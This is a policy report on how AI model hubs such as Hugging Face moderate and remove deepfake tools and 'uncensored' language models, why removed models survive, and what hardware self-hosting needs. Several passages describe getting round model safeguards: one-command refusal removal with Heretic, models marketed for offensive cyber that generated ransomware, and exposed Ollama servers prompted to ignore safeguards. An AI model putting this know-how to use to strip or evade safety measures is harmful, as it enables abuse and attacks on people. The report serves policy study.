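The test of the nine models is the strongest of the three findings because it is simple and easy to repeat. The 3% is a little less certain. It comes from using a language model to check for moderation that each Space's developer had written into the code, which would have missed safeguards inside the model itself. The 73% needs the most care. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But to protect users' privacy they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they counted requests, not people. Someone who kept getting an error message may have reworded the same request ten times. People whom other tools had already refused may also be overrepresented. Even so, about fifty requests a week to sexualise children, on a few new and unadvertised Spaces, is a serious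 finding under any of these readings.

In a reply reported by WIRED, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. US senator Margaret Wood Hassan quoted both statements in a letter to Delangue on 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering and what exactly had stopped it. She also asked how it reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had removed, and how people digitally undressed in this way could notify the company. She requested answers by 20 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for childhood referred the findings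 to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

The company's claim about filtering may well be true, since each Space is a program that its author can write in almost any way, and no single filter would fit all 1.5 million. But addressing the problem doesn't require one that does. The code review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to Hassan's letter, and Hugging Face could require developers of popular image tools to include a check if they want to stay on the site. AI Forensics used the open-weight model Gemma 4 to sort prompts in 33 languages. A commercial filter would have to be faster and make fewer mistakes, and some users would get around it, but asking for one is reasonable.

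Filters on Spaces would not change the weights, so the seven models that undressed the person in the test picture would still do so on a home computer. The audit complicates Gorwa and Veale's argument, because a single prompt was enough to test each model for one well-defined capability. But even when a hub can easily recognise a capability, it may have no good way to separate the harmful models from the useful ones. People also use these tools to remove backgrounds and restore old photographs, and if Hugging Face deleted every model that failed, it would lose most of the leading image editors in the test.

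Ordinary moderators could recognise some of the abusive posts and stored weights on Hugging Face without testing anything. AI Forensics found the undressing tools by searching for Spaces tagged as unsafe for work, and it found posts in which users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. When Civitai banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, and 404 Media easily identified what they were for. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that one prolific uploader mentioned a link to the Civitai archive project in a public profile. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

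*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models, including Wan 2.x, and that a few sites, including Civitai, distribute most of the variants. Moderators looking for adapters used to make such videos could therefore start with the derivatives of these base models.

### Models with their refusals removed

Language models modified to remove their refusals are harder to classify than deepfake adapters. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this modification. That is roughly one in every 450 models on the site.

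The count relies on uploaders' own tags. It leaves out altered models without such a tag and probably includes many repackaged copies of the same few models. Uploaders use the tags because they help interested people find the models and have not generally led to removal. If Hugging Face began deleting models based on the tags, uploaders would presumably stop using them. Staff would then have to test suspect models one by one, which is not feasible across the whole hub.

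It is also unclear whether these models break the rules. Hugging Face removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, and that removal fits the ban on content designed to gain unauthorised access. A general model that no longer refuses anything will help with an attack if someone asks, but it will also help with a novel or a chemistry question, and its uploader may never have mentioned hacking. The two models differ in intended use but could have identical capabilities.

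There are decent reasons to leave such models up. Researchers use them to build abuse detectors and to study how safeguards fail. Security testers need tools that attack a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little use to them. GitHub has long hosted Metasploit, a collection of working exploits, for the same reason. Some people want to write sexual fiction, and Bouchaud and Semenzin say they do not object to sexual material as such.

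The comparison with Metasploit is weaker than it looks. Metasploit's exploits mostly target known flaws, which system owners can often fix with an update, but a capable model can help an attacker look for flaws that nobody has found yet. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic", and warned that open-weight models were now almost as good as the best closed ones. Kurtz has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, since his company sells protection against cyberattacks, but his point about capability is sound, and it makes leaving up an uncensored model a more serious decision today than it was in 2023.

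The research argument also justifies only giving researchers and security testers some way to get the models, not the downloads open to anyone with an email address that its defenders usually want. Hugging Face could require uploaders to approve each user by hand, and could delete the models of uploaders who refuse. When its staff considered gating GPT-4chan, they could not find a mechanism that would restrict the model to research, and they were right that no gate can guarantee this. A gate could still turn away many casual users if someone competent read the applications, which is nobody's job at present.

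Skilled security testers and attackers who lost access to these models could make new ones from the original weights. Removing or gating the models would therefore mostly affect people who can download a finished model but cannot alter one. That group probably includes most of the people who make deepfakes of classmates, so the case for removal is strong there. The case is weaker for serious cyberattacks, and depends on how much harm an unskilled person can now do with a capable model.

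## What happened when hubs removed models

Hugging Face can delete a model quickly, but a government that requests a deletion wants the model to stay unavailable. Accounts of removals usually cover who complained and what the hub did, but much less often what happened to copies of the model. The outcome depends partly on who wanted the model removed, because hub staff, rights holders, payment companies and publishers have different powers and different reasons to persist.

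### Decisions by hub staff

GPT-4chan, a language model trained on hateful forum posts, appeared on Hugging Face in the summer of 2022. Its maker, the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, had used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum 4chan. Researchers objected, and according to Gorwa and Veale, Delangue stepped in three days after the upload. He first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment, which would have made it harder for people without technical skills to use. Staff later blocked access completely, relying largely on their own judgement because Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. It is unclear what happened to the downloaded copies, but people without one could have made a very similar model, because Kilcher had built his from an open model, GPT-J, and a published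 dataset of more than 130 million posts.

It is less clear what prompted Hugging Face to remove models imitating Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Gorwa and Veale examined two from 2023 that made the Chinese leader appear to sing. For one, the company published a partly redacted request dated 22 August 2023, but outsiders could not tell whether it came from a government, the owner of the underlying software or somebody else. For the other, it published no request. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder personally removed one of them, citing the software licence's ban on political uses and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent.

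Models that did the same thing with President Biden's voice stayed up, although both grounds would seem to cover them too. Nothing published proves that Hugging Face removed the models to please Beijing, although 404 Media published its findings weeks after the company confirmed that China was blocking its site. In 2021, a Beijing industry association had asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi's speech, saying they broke Chinese law. Two years later, Gorwa and Veale could still open many of the listed pages from Europe. Nobody seems to have recorded whether copies of the removed singing models survived. As with GPT-4chan, the software used to make them was public, and recordings of Xi's speeches are easy to find.

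In the most recent case, an uploader removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model, and put "for offensive cyber" in the new version's name. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took this version down in early October 2026 and did not answer questions about why it had removed this model and left similar ones up. In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, to anyone who accepted some conditions, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model. A different account had a GLM-5.3 derivative described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware.

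People who wanted a model for cyberattacks could still find several alternatives on the same site after the hub removed one page. The alternatives remained because the hub applied its rule inconsistently, not because users re-uploaded the removed model.

### Copyright notices and withdrawn releases

In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language model only to researchers it approved. Within about a week, somebody had shared the weights over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from each other instead of from a central site. Meta sent copyright notices over copies and over tools for fetching them, including one on GitHub. The notices could bring down individual pages, but Meta had no single company to notify about the torrent, and the weights remained easy to get.

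Takedown notices can also fail because the complaint is wrong. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade association demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, saying it bypassed copy protection. GitHub complied, but after a public outcry and legal advice that the program did not break any protection, it restored youtube-dl and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims, Gorwa and Veale report. The program is ordinary software, but a hub would face the same problem with a disputed model, because deleting the file is cheaper than paying lawyers and engineers to check whether the complaint is valid.

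Publishers sometimes withdraw their own models. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and withdrew it almost at once, explaining that the team had missed a toxicity test the company required. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back on Hugging Face. Microsoft had released the models under a permissive licence that let anyone republish them, so the hub had no obvious ground for deleting the copies. The withdrawal came too late even though Microsoft acted within days and had full control of the original page, which seem to be the best conditions for a lasting removal.

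### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai made by far the largest removal, under pressure from companies that process card payments. It tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned all models designed to recreate real people. Civitai cited both the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. The payment companies did not have to inspect any models themselves, because they could threaten Civitai's income and leave it to work out which ones to delete.

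Civitai's users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord when the company first signalled that its rules would change. They sped up when it announced the ban and gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. One user wrote a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, and hundreds of people were still in the Discord channel looking for others.

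That is about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. The share that survived is probably higher, because the archivists had not finished and people may have kept copies on other sites or their own disks. Still, after two months, a well-organised group with advance notice and a purpose-built tool had put only a minority of the models back on the largest hub.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that some of the re-uploads stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. It argues that they violated the hub's ban on sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the same policy, which can be read either way.

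Hugging Face could have recognised these models quite easily. Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet listed a SHA-256 hash for each deleted model, which is the same for every exact copy of a file. Civitai used the same hashes to identify models on its own site. If Civitai had shared them, Hugging Face could have compared hashes to find every unaltered copy, even those that had been renamed. Users could have avoided detection by changing the files slightly, but they would have had to do so for thousands of models. Nothing suggests that the two companies tried this.

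### How often removed models survive

Three surveys from 2026 found many removed or removable models still in circulation, though none of them measured how often a removal fails.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models advertised for purposes that at least one major hub forbids or restricts. It found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, and about three-quarters were for sexual or nude images. About 41% had copies on more than one hub, and 12% were still accessible after their original platform banned them. The paper links the surviving models to an archive site that publishes no content policy. Large numbers of models appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

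*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives a higher figure. The researchers spent six weeks collecting posts from a 4chan board where people request fake nude images. The posts and the guides they linked to led to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all the links went through a single archive site, which the researchers decline to name. Of the models shared on that site, 63% had been deleted from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once and could still be downloaded.

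Cui and colleagues collected only working links, so their sample could not include models that had vanished completely, and it does not show that 63% of models survived. The 12% found by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. Calculating a survival rate would require a list of everything a hub deleted, and the Zurich spreadsheet is the closest thing to one.

The third survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the security company 10a Labs (2026), identified 3,471 original language models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. The company concludes that deleting an original has little effect, because the copies sit in other accounts and on other sites. This is plausible for popular models, but the copies are spread unevenly. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, more than nine each, so the rest average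 fewer than two and some may have none.

Copying is also more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, which had made 936, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs asserts that those 936 copies persist elsewhere, but it did not check. If they were the only compressed versions of some models, the account's disappearance may have substantially reduced the supply.

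Cases that reach the press are an even less representative sample. Journalists write about a removal when people protest or copies turn up, not when a model quietly disappears. Hugging Face's public list of government and industry requests contained only ten entries in November 2023, and one of the Xi removals was made without a request. The reported cases therefore probably make removal look less effective than it is.

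Archivists, at least, believe that models get lost. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a members-only BitTorrent site that rewards people for sharing models, with four times the usual credit for sharing the only remaining copy. Park explains that a model is lost if its uploader deletes it and nobody else has kept a copy. At the end of November 2026, the site's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them models with their refusals removed. All the original pages were still up on Hugging Face, so the archive had not yet had to replace any of them.

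### The arithmetic of re-uploading

Famous models come back after deletion and obscure ones may not, because more people hold copies of the famous ones. If n people hold a copy and each independently uploads it again with probability p, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n. The model therefore returns with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

If one holder in a thousand would re-upload the model (p = 0.001), the probability that it returns is about 9.5% with 100 holders, about 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. This probability depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of re-uploads, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 in these three cases. A removal is likely to last only if the hub acts while that number is well below one.

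Nobody has measured p, and it certainly varies. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* gives a rough indication of how few people share models when they have no need to. The site turns Hugging Face models into torrents. Its home page listed the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B with 7.3 million downloads and seven people sharing it, or about one sharer per million downloads. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of 7.3 million holders would bring back a deleted model is over 99.9%. The comparison is crude because one person can account for many downloads, and more people would presumably start sharing the model if Hugging Face deleted it.

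The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose half of all deletions make people angry, giving each holder a 0.002 probability of re-uploading, and the other half interest nobody. The average p is still 0.001, but a model with 10,000 holders now returns only about half the time. Coordination, on the other hand, can make a model more likely to return. In the Civitai case, a few people with a batch program could restore thousands of models, and it hardly mattered how many others had copies. Civitai also gave them time to prepare, which probably raised both n and p.

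Whether a removed model returns also depends on its holders' motives. HiddenLayer, a security company, found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed data-stealing software. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads by the time the hub removed it on 7 May 2026, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). With so many holders, the calculation would imply that its return was nearly certain, but hardly anyone except the attacker would want to pass it on. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face disabled five other malicious models in November 2026, a copy of one was still live on Ollama.

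Wang and colleagues found that some people who sell image models try to keep copies from circulating by putting words in their descriptions that other hubs' moderators are likely to act on. Anyone who re-uploads the model then risks having it blocked. The sellers evidently think moderation works well enough to deter copying.

Early removal and gated access both limit the number of people who have the file (n). Gating may also reduce the probability that each person shares it (p), because people who have given their names have more to lose. If a gate admits 1,000 people and p stays at 0.001, the model still has a 63% chance of leaking. If giving their names makes each person ten times less likely to share it, the chance falls to about 9.5%. Gating can still fail, as it did when a single leak spread LLaMA's weights even though Meta had chosen who received them. Adding a gate after months of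 open downloads does much less, since it cannot reduce the number of people who already have the file.

The calculation also leaves out people who remake the model. This mattered little when removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work. In late 2025 a free program called Heretic made it possible with a single command, and 10a Labs found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from about 89 a month to about 338. As long as the original model is available, it hardly matters whether anyone kept a copy of an uncensored version. Re-uploading matters much more for a large base model, or for an adapter trained on photographs that nobody else has.

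### Erased or only harder to find

The calculation counts a model as returned once one copy is online, even though a copy that nobody can find does little harm. The Civitai models re-uploaded to Hugging Face were hard to find. Their pages had names like "LORA" and "Test model" and did not mention the person depicted, so searching the hub for a celebrity's name turned up nothing. Users had to know about a separate website the archivists had built, where they could enter a model's old name, link or hash and get the new address. 404 Media needed both that site and the Zurich spreadsheet to locate the models.

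Disguising the models hid them from casual users as well as moderators. The people who still found them probably belonged to a forum or chat group where someone had posted the link, so an index of such links is a second target for removal. The archive site that Wang and colleagues studied is also an index, with descriptions and links to files hosted on other platforms. Deleting the files would break its links, while closing the site would leave the files online with few people able to identify them. Neither step would be final, because other archivists could rebuild the archive from a saved copy.

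The best evidence that ease of access affects use comes from language models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of their descriptions, 43% mentioned Ollama and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's registry, which lets developers install it with one command. The number of new applications also began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, months before Heretic caused the surge in new uncensored models.

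This is a correlation, and developers may mention Ollama because it is popular for every kind of model. Still, it suggests that most of them use whatever is easiest to install and ignore the thousands of alternatives. If so, removing a model from a convenient registry could substantially reduce its use, even if the weights stayed online elsewhere.

The evidence is thinner for deepfakes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked what people shared on 4chan and found a brief rise in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban, which suggests that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. The closure of MrDeepFakes, a large marketplace for sexual deepfakes, on 4 May could also have caused the rise. In September a 4chan user asked where to find more adapters than the original post linked, which at least shows that some people no longer knew where to look. A better test would compare downloads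 of the 5,000 re-uploaded models with downloads of the originals on Civitai. Hugging Face and Civitai have those figures, but no such comparison appears to be public.

Even removing all of these models would have protected some victims much more than others. Of the adapters for specific people that Cui and colleagues found, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. But 56% of the targets in the fake images and videos on the board, and 60% of those in the videos, were not celebrities. A general video model such as Wan can start from a single photograph, so making a fake video of a classmate doesn't require an adapter trained on their face. Civitai's ban covered models of named people, so it did not apply to these general tools.

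## Getting and running a model without a large host

Someone who wants to avoid large hosts needs another source for the weights and a machine with enough memory to run them. Another source is easy to find for a well-known model. The machine can be a bigger obstacle. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need equipment that few people own.

### Other sources for the weights

ModelScope, which Alibaba set up in November 2022, is the main Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. *The problem* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, reports that ModelScope has more than 10,000 models, compared with more than a million on Hugging Face. Much of the gap is probably adapters, compressed copies and other derivatives, because Chinese developers tend to put their main releases on both sites. For example, the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a very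 large Chinese model released in July 2026, links to ModelScope at the top.

If the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3, an American company could still get it from ModelScope. The download might be slow, since ModelScope's servers are mainly for users in mainland China, but the company would need to download the model only once. The US government could threaten the foreign business of ModelScope's owner, Alibaba, but the Chinese government has far more legal power over the site.

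Publishers can also distribute the files themselves. Meta has offered its Llama models through a form on its own website, and the French developer Mistral released early models in 2023 by posting torrent links on social media. Files shared by torrent, like the leaked LLaMA weights, have no central site that could receive a removal order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that Chinese open weights circulate on both hubs and independent torrents.

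Size makes all these routes less convenient. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, so a home user with a 100-megabit connection would need about 35 hours to download it, and a publisher serving a thousand copies would have to send 1.56 petabytes. Volunteers who compress such models have trouble storing the results. The maker of *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* asks for donations because storage on Hugging Face is "becoming the main bottleneck". Hugging Face therefore has more influence over people who repackage giant models than over people who share small adapters, and could discourage repackaging just by raising its storage prices.

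### China without Hugging Face

Developers in China have lacked ordinary access to Hugging Face for three years. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, by L-Squared for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the first weeks. A user reported in May 2023 that the site was unreachable. It soon came back, but by 12 September it was unreachable again. A Beijing engineer ran network tests, contacted the company and concluded that the block came from inside China. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face later confirmed this and called the block "regrettable".

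The reason is unclear. L-Squared thought the most likely explanation was China's generative AI rules, which had taken effect on 15 August 2023. These rules subject public AI services to censorship requirements, and Hugging Face offered demonstrations of many models that did not comply. The government may also have wanted developers to move to Chinese platforms.

Those platforms were poor substitutes at the time. Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, had more than 10 million users, but a search there for "Llama" returned about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face. ModelScope had just over 1,000 models. Baidu's AI Studio accepted only work that used Baidu's own software framework, so most developers would have had to convert their models first. Chinese technology companies were also reluctant to contribute to hubs that their competitors ran, a problem Hugging Face had avoided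 by staying neutral.

Many developers kept using Hugging Face despite the block. Researchers at companies and universities generally had legal access to a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around it. Some individual programmers had no stable VPN, and others were afraid to use one after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had.

Users don't need a VPN to download from a mirror, a site that offers the same files from another address. HF-Mirror describes itself as a public-interest project that helps developers in China download models quickly and reliably. According to its instructions, users can change one setting to make Hugging Face's own download program fetch files from the mirror. According to Xinference's *Download Sources*, its program for running models downloads from ModelScope automatically if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese.

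Since 2023, Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and they publish them on a site that their government blocks. One Chinese commenter predicted in 2023 that the block would leave the country's AI field "inevitably" behind. The block clearly did not stop developers from getting or sharing models, but nobody can measure how much faster they would have progressed without it.

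The government may never have meant to stop them. If it wanted to keep the general public away from uncensored chatbots, the block may have worked quite well, because casual users are the least likely to set up a mirror. The block may also now cover Hugging Face's Spaces. An answer in the company's forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China* cites users who can no longer reach them, but no formal measurements. A mirror of the stored files would not replace Spaces, because somebody would also have to pay for the computers that run them.

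China's experience is weaker evidence about what would happen if Hugging Face deleted a model. The block left the originals online, so a mirror could keep copying them. After a deletion, a mirror would have only the files it had already saved. A government that controls only its own networks therefore has a harder time restricting access to a model than one that can give orders to the hub.

### How much memory a model needs

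To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in memory. The space they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a common level of compression, each weight takes half a byte. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 3.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and needs about 377 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs 1,400 GB. Many data-centre chips have 80 GB of memory, so Kimi K3 would need 18 of them, not counting working memory.

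The real requirement is higher. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the GPU rental firm Hyperstack measured the downloaded files at 1,560.94 GB. Moonshot publishes most of the weights in a 4-bit format, but each small block of weights also needs a shared scaling factor, and some parts of the model use 16 bits. The average is about 4.5 bits per weight, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips.

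Hyperstack used 32 chips. Its software gives every chip an equal slice of each layer, so the number of chips has to divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The largest number that does is 32, and the next largest is 16. With 16 chips, each would need to hold about 91 GiB of weights, but an 80 GB chip has room for only about 79 GiB. With 32, the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch, at a cost of $64 an hour.

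Newer chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Runpod rents out such a machine for about $72 an hour. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users, according to Northflank (2026). These are small sums for a company, but anyone who rents the hardware still depends on a host, even if that host sees less than an inference provider would.

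Kimi K3 needs much less computation than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to separate groups called experts. For each token, the small piece of text processed at one step, it uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or about 104 billion weights in total. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the model may use different ones for the next token. This design suits computers with plenty of memory but modest processors, such as high-end desktops.

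### What compression and smaller models change

Quantising below 4 bits makes some very large models small enough to run on a desktop computer that an individual could buy. Codersera, a developer blog, describes a version of GLM-5.2 that averages about 2.5 bits per weight and takes up 239 GB instead of 1.51 TB, so it fits on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* prices that machine at around $14,000. In Unsloth's *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5*, an even smaller version produced about 21.6 tokens a second on such a Mac, which is faster than most people read. Codersera expects 3 to 9 tokens a second from consumer hardware more generally.

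Kimi K3 is harder to shrink. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, offers a 594 GB "1-bit" version that averages about 1.7 bits per weight. In its guide *Kimi K3*, Unsloth suggests running this version on a Mac Studio linked to another device with 128 GB of memory. The Mac would presumably need 512 GB, a configuration that Thunder Compute prices at more than $24,000.

| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Compressed further | Machine that can hold the compressed version |
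|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | not needed | Ordinary laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | not needed | Desktop with ample memory, or one 80 GB chip |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 239 GB | Mac Studio with 256 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (actual files: 1,561 GB) | 594 GB | Server, or two linked desktop machines |

Compression at this level reduces quality somewhat. Unsloth measured how often compressed versions of Kimi K3 predicted the same most likely next token as the original. The rate was about 79% for the 594 GB version and about 90% for an 861 GB version. A different prediction is not necessarily a worse one, because there are often several reasonable next words. But small errors can accumulate over a long task, and long tasks are the main reason to want a model like Kimi K3.

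The quality of a compressed model also depends on who compressed it. Unsloth tested another group's 619 GB version and found it far worse than its own smaller one. The other group's version had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 54.6, compared with 2.6 for Unsloth's version and 1.5 for the original. Unsloth has an interest in making rivals look bad, but the difference is too large to dismiss. If a deleted model survives on another site only as a badly compressed copy, that copy may be almost useless.

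It is unclear how far Kimi K3 can be compressed. AtomicChat, which also publishes compressed models, got it down to about 540 GB and noted that even well-equipped machines have at most 512 GB of memory. *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports a 330 GB version, which uses less than one bit per weight. This version matched the original on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and scored 79% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 85% for the original. The uploader has not yet published the method, and these tests are weak evidence of how the model handles long tasks. If it performs well in ordinary use, a single desktop machine could run the largest open-weight model of summer 2026.

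Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a large one's answers. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The distilled model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models of October 2024, had scored 60%. At 4 bits the distilled model needs only about 4 GB. It was certainly not as good as Claude at everything, but someone who wanted help with science questions no longer needed a host.

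### Self-hosted models in the open

Most self-hosting is invisible from the internet. Ollama, for example, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on by default. A user can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and some do so without adding a password. Researchers can find these exposed machines by scanning internet addresses for Ollama's replies.

*Silent Brothers* reports the largest such scan, which security researchers at SentinelLABS ran with Censys, a firm that maps devices on the internet. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, they found Ollama at 175,108 addresses in 130 countries. Of these addresses, 36% turned up only once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings. Home internet addresses change, so the total may count some machines several times. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, from September 2025, gives a single-day count of about 21,100, which is a better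 guide to the number online at any moment.

The machines mostly ran small models, as expected from the memory calculation. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the quantised versions used 4 bits per parameter, so a typical model needed between 4 and 7 GB. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families. At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see only some of the instructions and could not see what people asked.

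These machines are a skewed sample of self-hosting. Their owners left them open to strangers, either by mistake or because they did not mind, and someone who has spent $14,000 on a machine for GLM-5.2 is probably more careful. The scan also finished before GLM-5.2 existed. It shows that many people self-host small models, but a government cannot use it to work out how many run large ones.

About 32% of them were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which could switch them off if they had reason to. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, where SentinelLABS found that often nobody had the authority to act. The researchers could not identify the type of network for between 16% and 19%, depending on the method.

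Anyone who finds an exposed machine can also send it prompts for free and without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use such machines to write spam and phishing messages in bulk. About 5,000 of the exposed machines were both capable and reliable, and were online 87% of the time on average. A person may therefore be able to use models of this size without a host or a computer that can run them.

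Organisations with their own servers can self-host much larger models, sometimes for good reasons. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it first asked closed models to analyse the attacker's commands, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. The investigators got the analysis they needed without sending sensitive data to another company. An attacker with similar servers could run the model in the same way.

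### How long new abilities take to escape

A new ability usually appears in a closed model before any downloadable model matches it. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on an index combining many tests and found that the open ones had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The delay may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

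Many governments care most about cyberattacks, and the gap between open-weight and closed models in this area is fairly well measured. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. One network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company.

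Later evidence is similar. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in October 2026. In a separate experiment, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

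Not everyone can run an openly released model on their own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. The estimate may be out of date, but there seems to be no newer one of this kind.

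The delay may have grown for the most demanding abilities. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits, less than a tenth of GLM-5.2. Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model on one such card would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, the total delay would be close to two years. This is one practitioner's forecast, and it may be too optimistic because Osman is enthusiastic about local AI.

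Even when a model fits on people's own machines, slow hardware also keeps them dependent on hosts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network. A Mac Studio writing 21.6 tokens a second would need 54 days to produce that many. A real attempt would take less time, because many of the tokens are text that the model reads, which is faster than writing. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the publisher's advertised prices. Someone who wants to run many attacks at once has a strong reason to use a paid service, unless the service is likely to notice the attacks.

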